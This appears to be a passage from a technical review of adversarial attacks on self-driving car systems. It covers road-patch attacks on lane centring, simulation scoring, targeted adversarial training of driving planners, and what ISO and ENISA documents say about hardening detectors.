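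*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites road-surface patches that made an automated lane-centring system leave its lane before a driver would have had time to react. It calls for tests on real hardware in which the car responds to what its cameras see. *AD²* (2026) also lets the car respond to what its cameras see, but in simulation. Its score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction. A car that finishes the route scores 80 if it runs one stop sign and 50 if it hits a pedestrian.

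Adversarial training can improve scores of this kind, at least when the attack is a dangerous traffic situation and not an altered image. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained two planners on scenes designed to expose each one's weaknesses. The simulated collision rate fell from 28.0% to 12.2% for one and from 37.5% to 19.2% for the other. Training on dangerous scenes that were not aimed at a particular planner gave rates of 19.1% and 38.8%, so it did not help the second planner. Matching the attack to the model mattered here, as it does in joint training. Training on the untargeted scenes also gave some of the best scores in tests that replayed recorded traffic that did not react to the car, so a good score in such a test did not guarantee fewer collisions.

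### Industry practice and standards

The tests on production cars do not show whether the manufacturers had used adversarial training. The low success rates in the four-car study could partly reflect hardened detectors, or just detectors that differed from the public ones. Wang, Xie and colleagues told the manufacturers about their results before publication, but the study does not describe any changes that followed.

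ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) covers AI in the safety-related systems of series-production vehicles, including the risk that faulty outputs lead the vehicle to behave unsafely. It describes properties that a manufacturer can use to argue that an AI system is safe. ISO says the document does not focus on the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks, so it is unlikely to require adversarial training of detectors. Its chapter on choosing development measures gives examples, and hardening would fit there as one option among several.

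*Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (2021), a report by the European Union's cybersecurity agency (ENISA) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses the security risks and the policy background. It is not a regulation and cannot oblige a carmaker to harden a detector. A carmaker that wanted to use hardening in a safety argument would need to show that the whole vehicle has fewer missed stops and collisions, because a lower attack success rate per frame can leave both unchanged.
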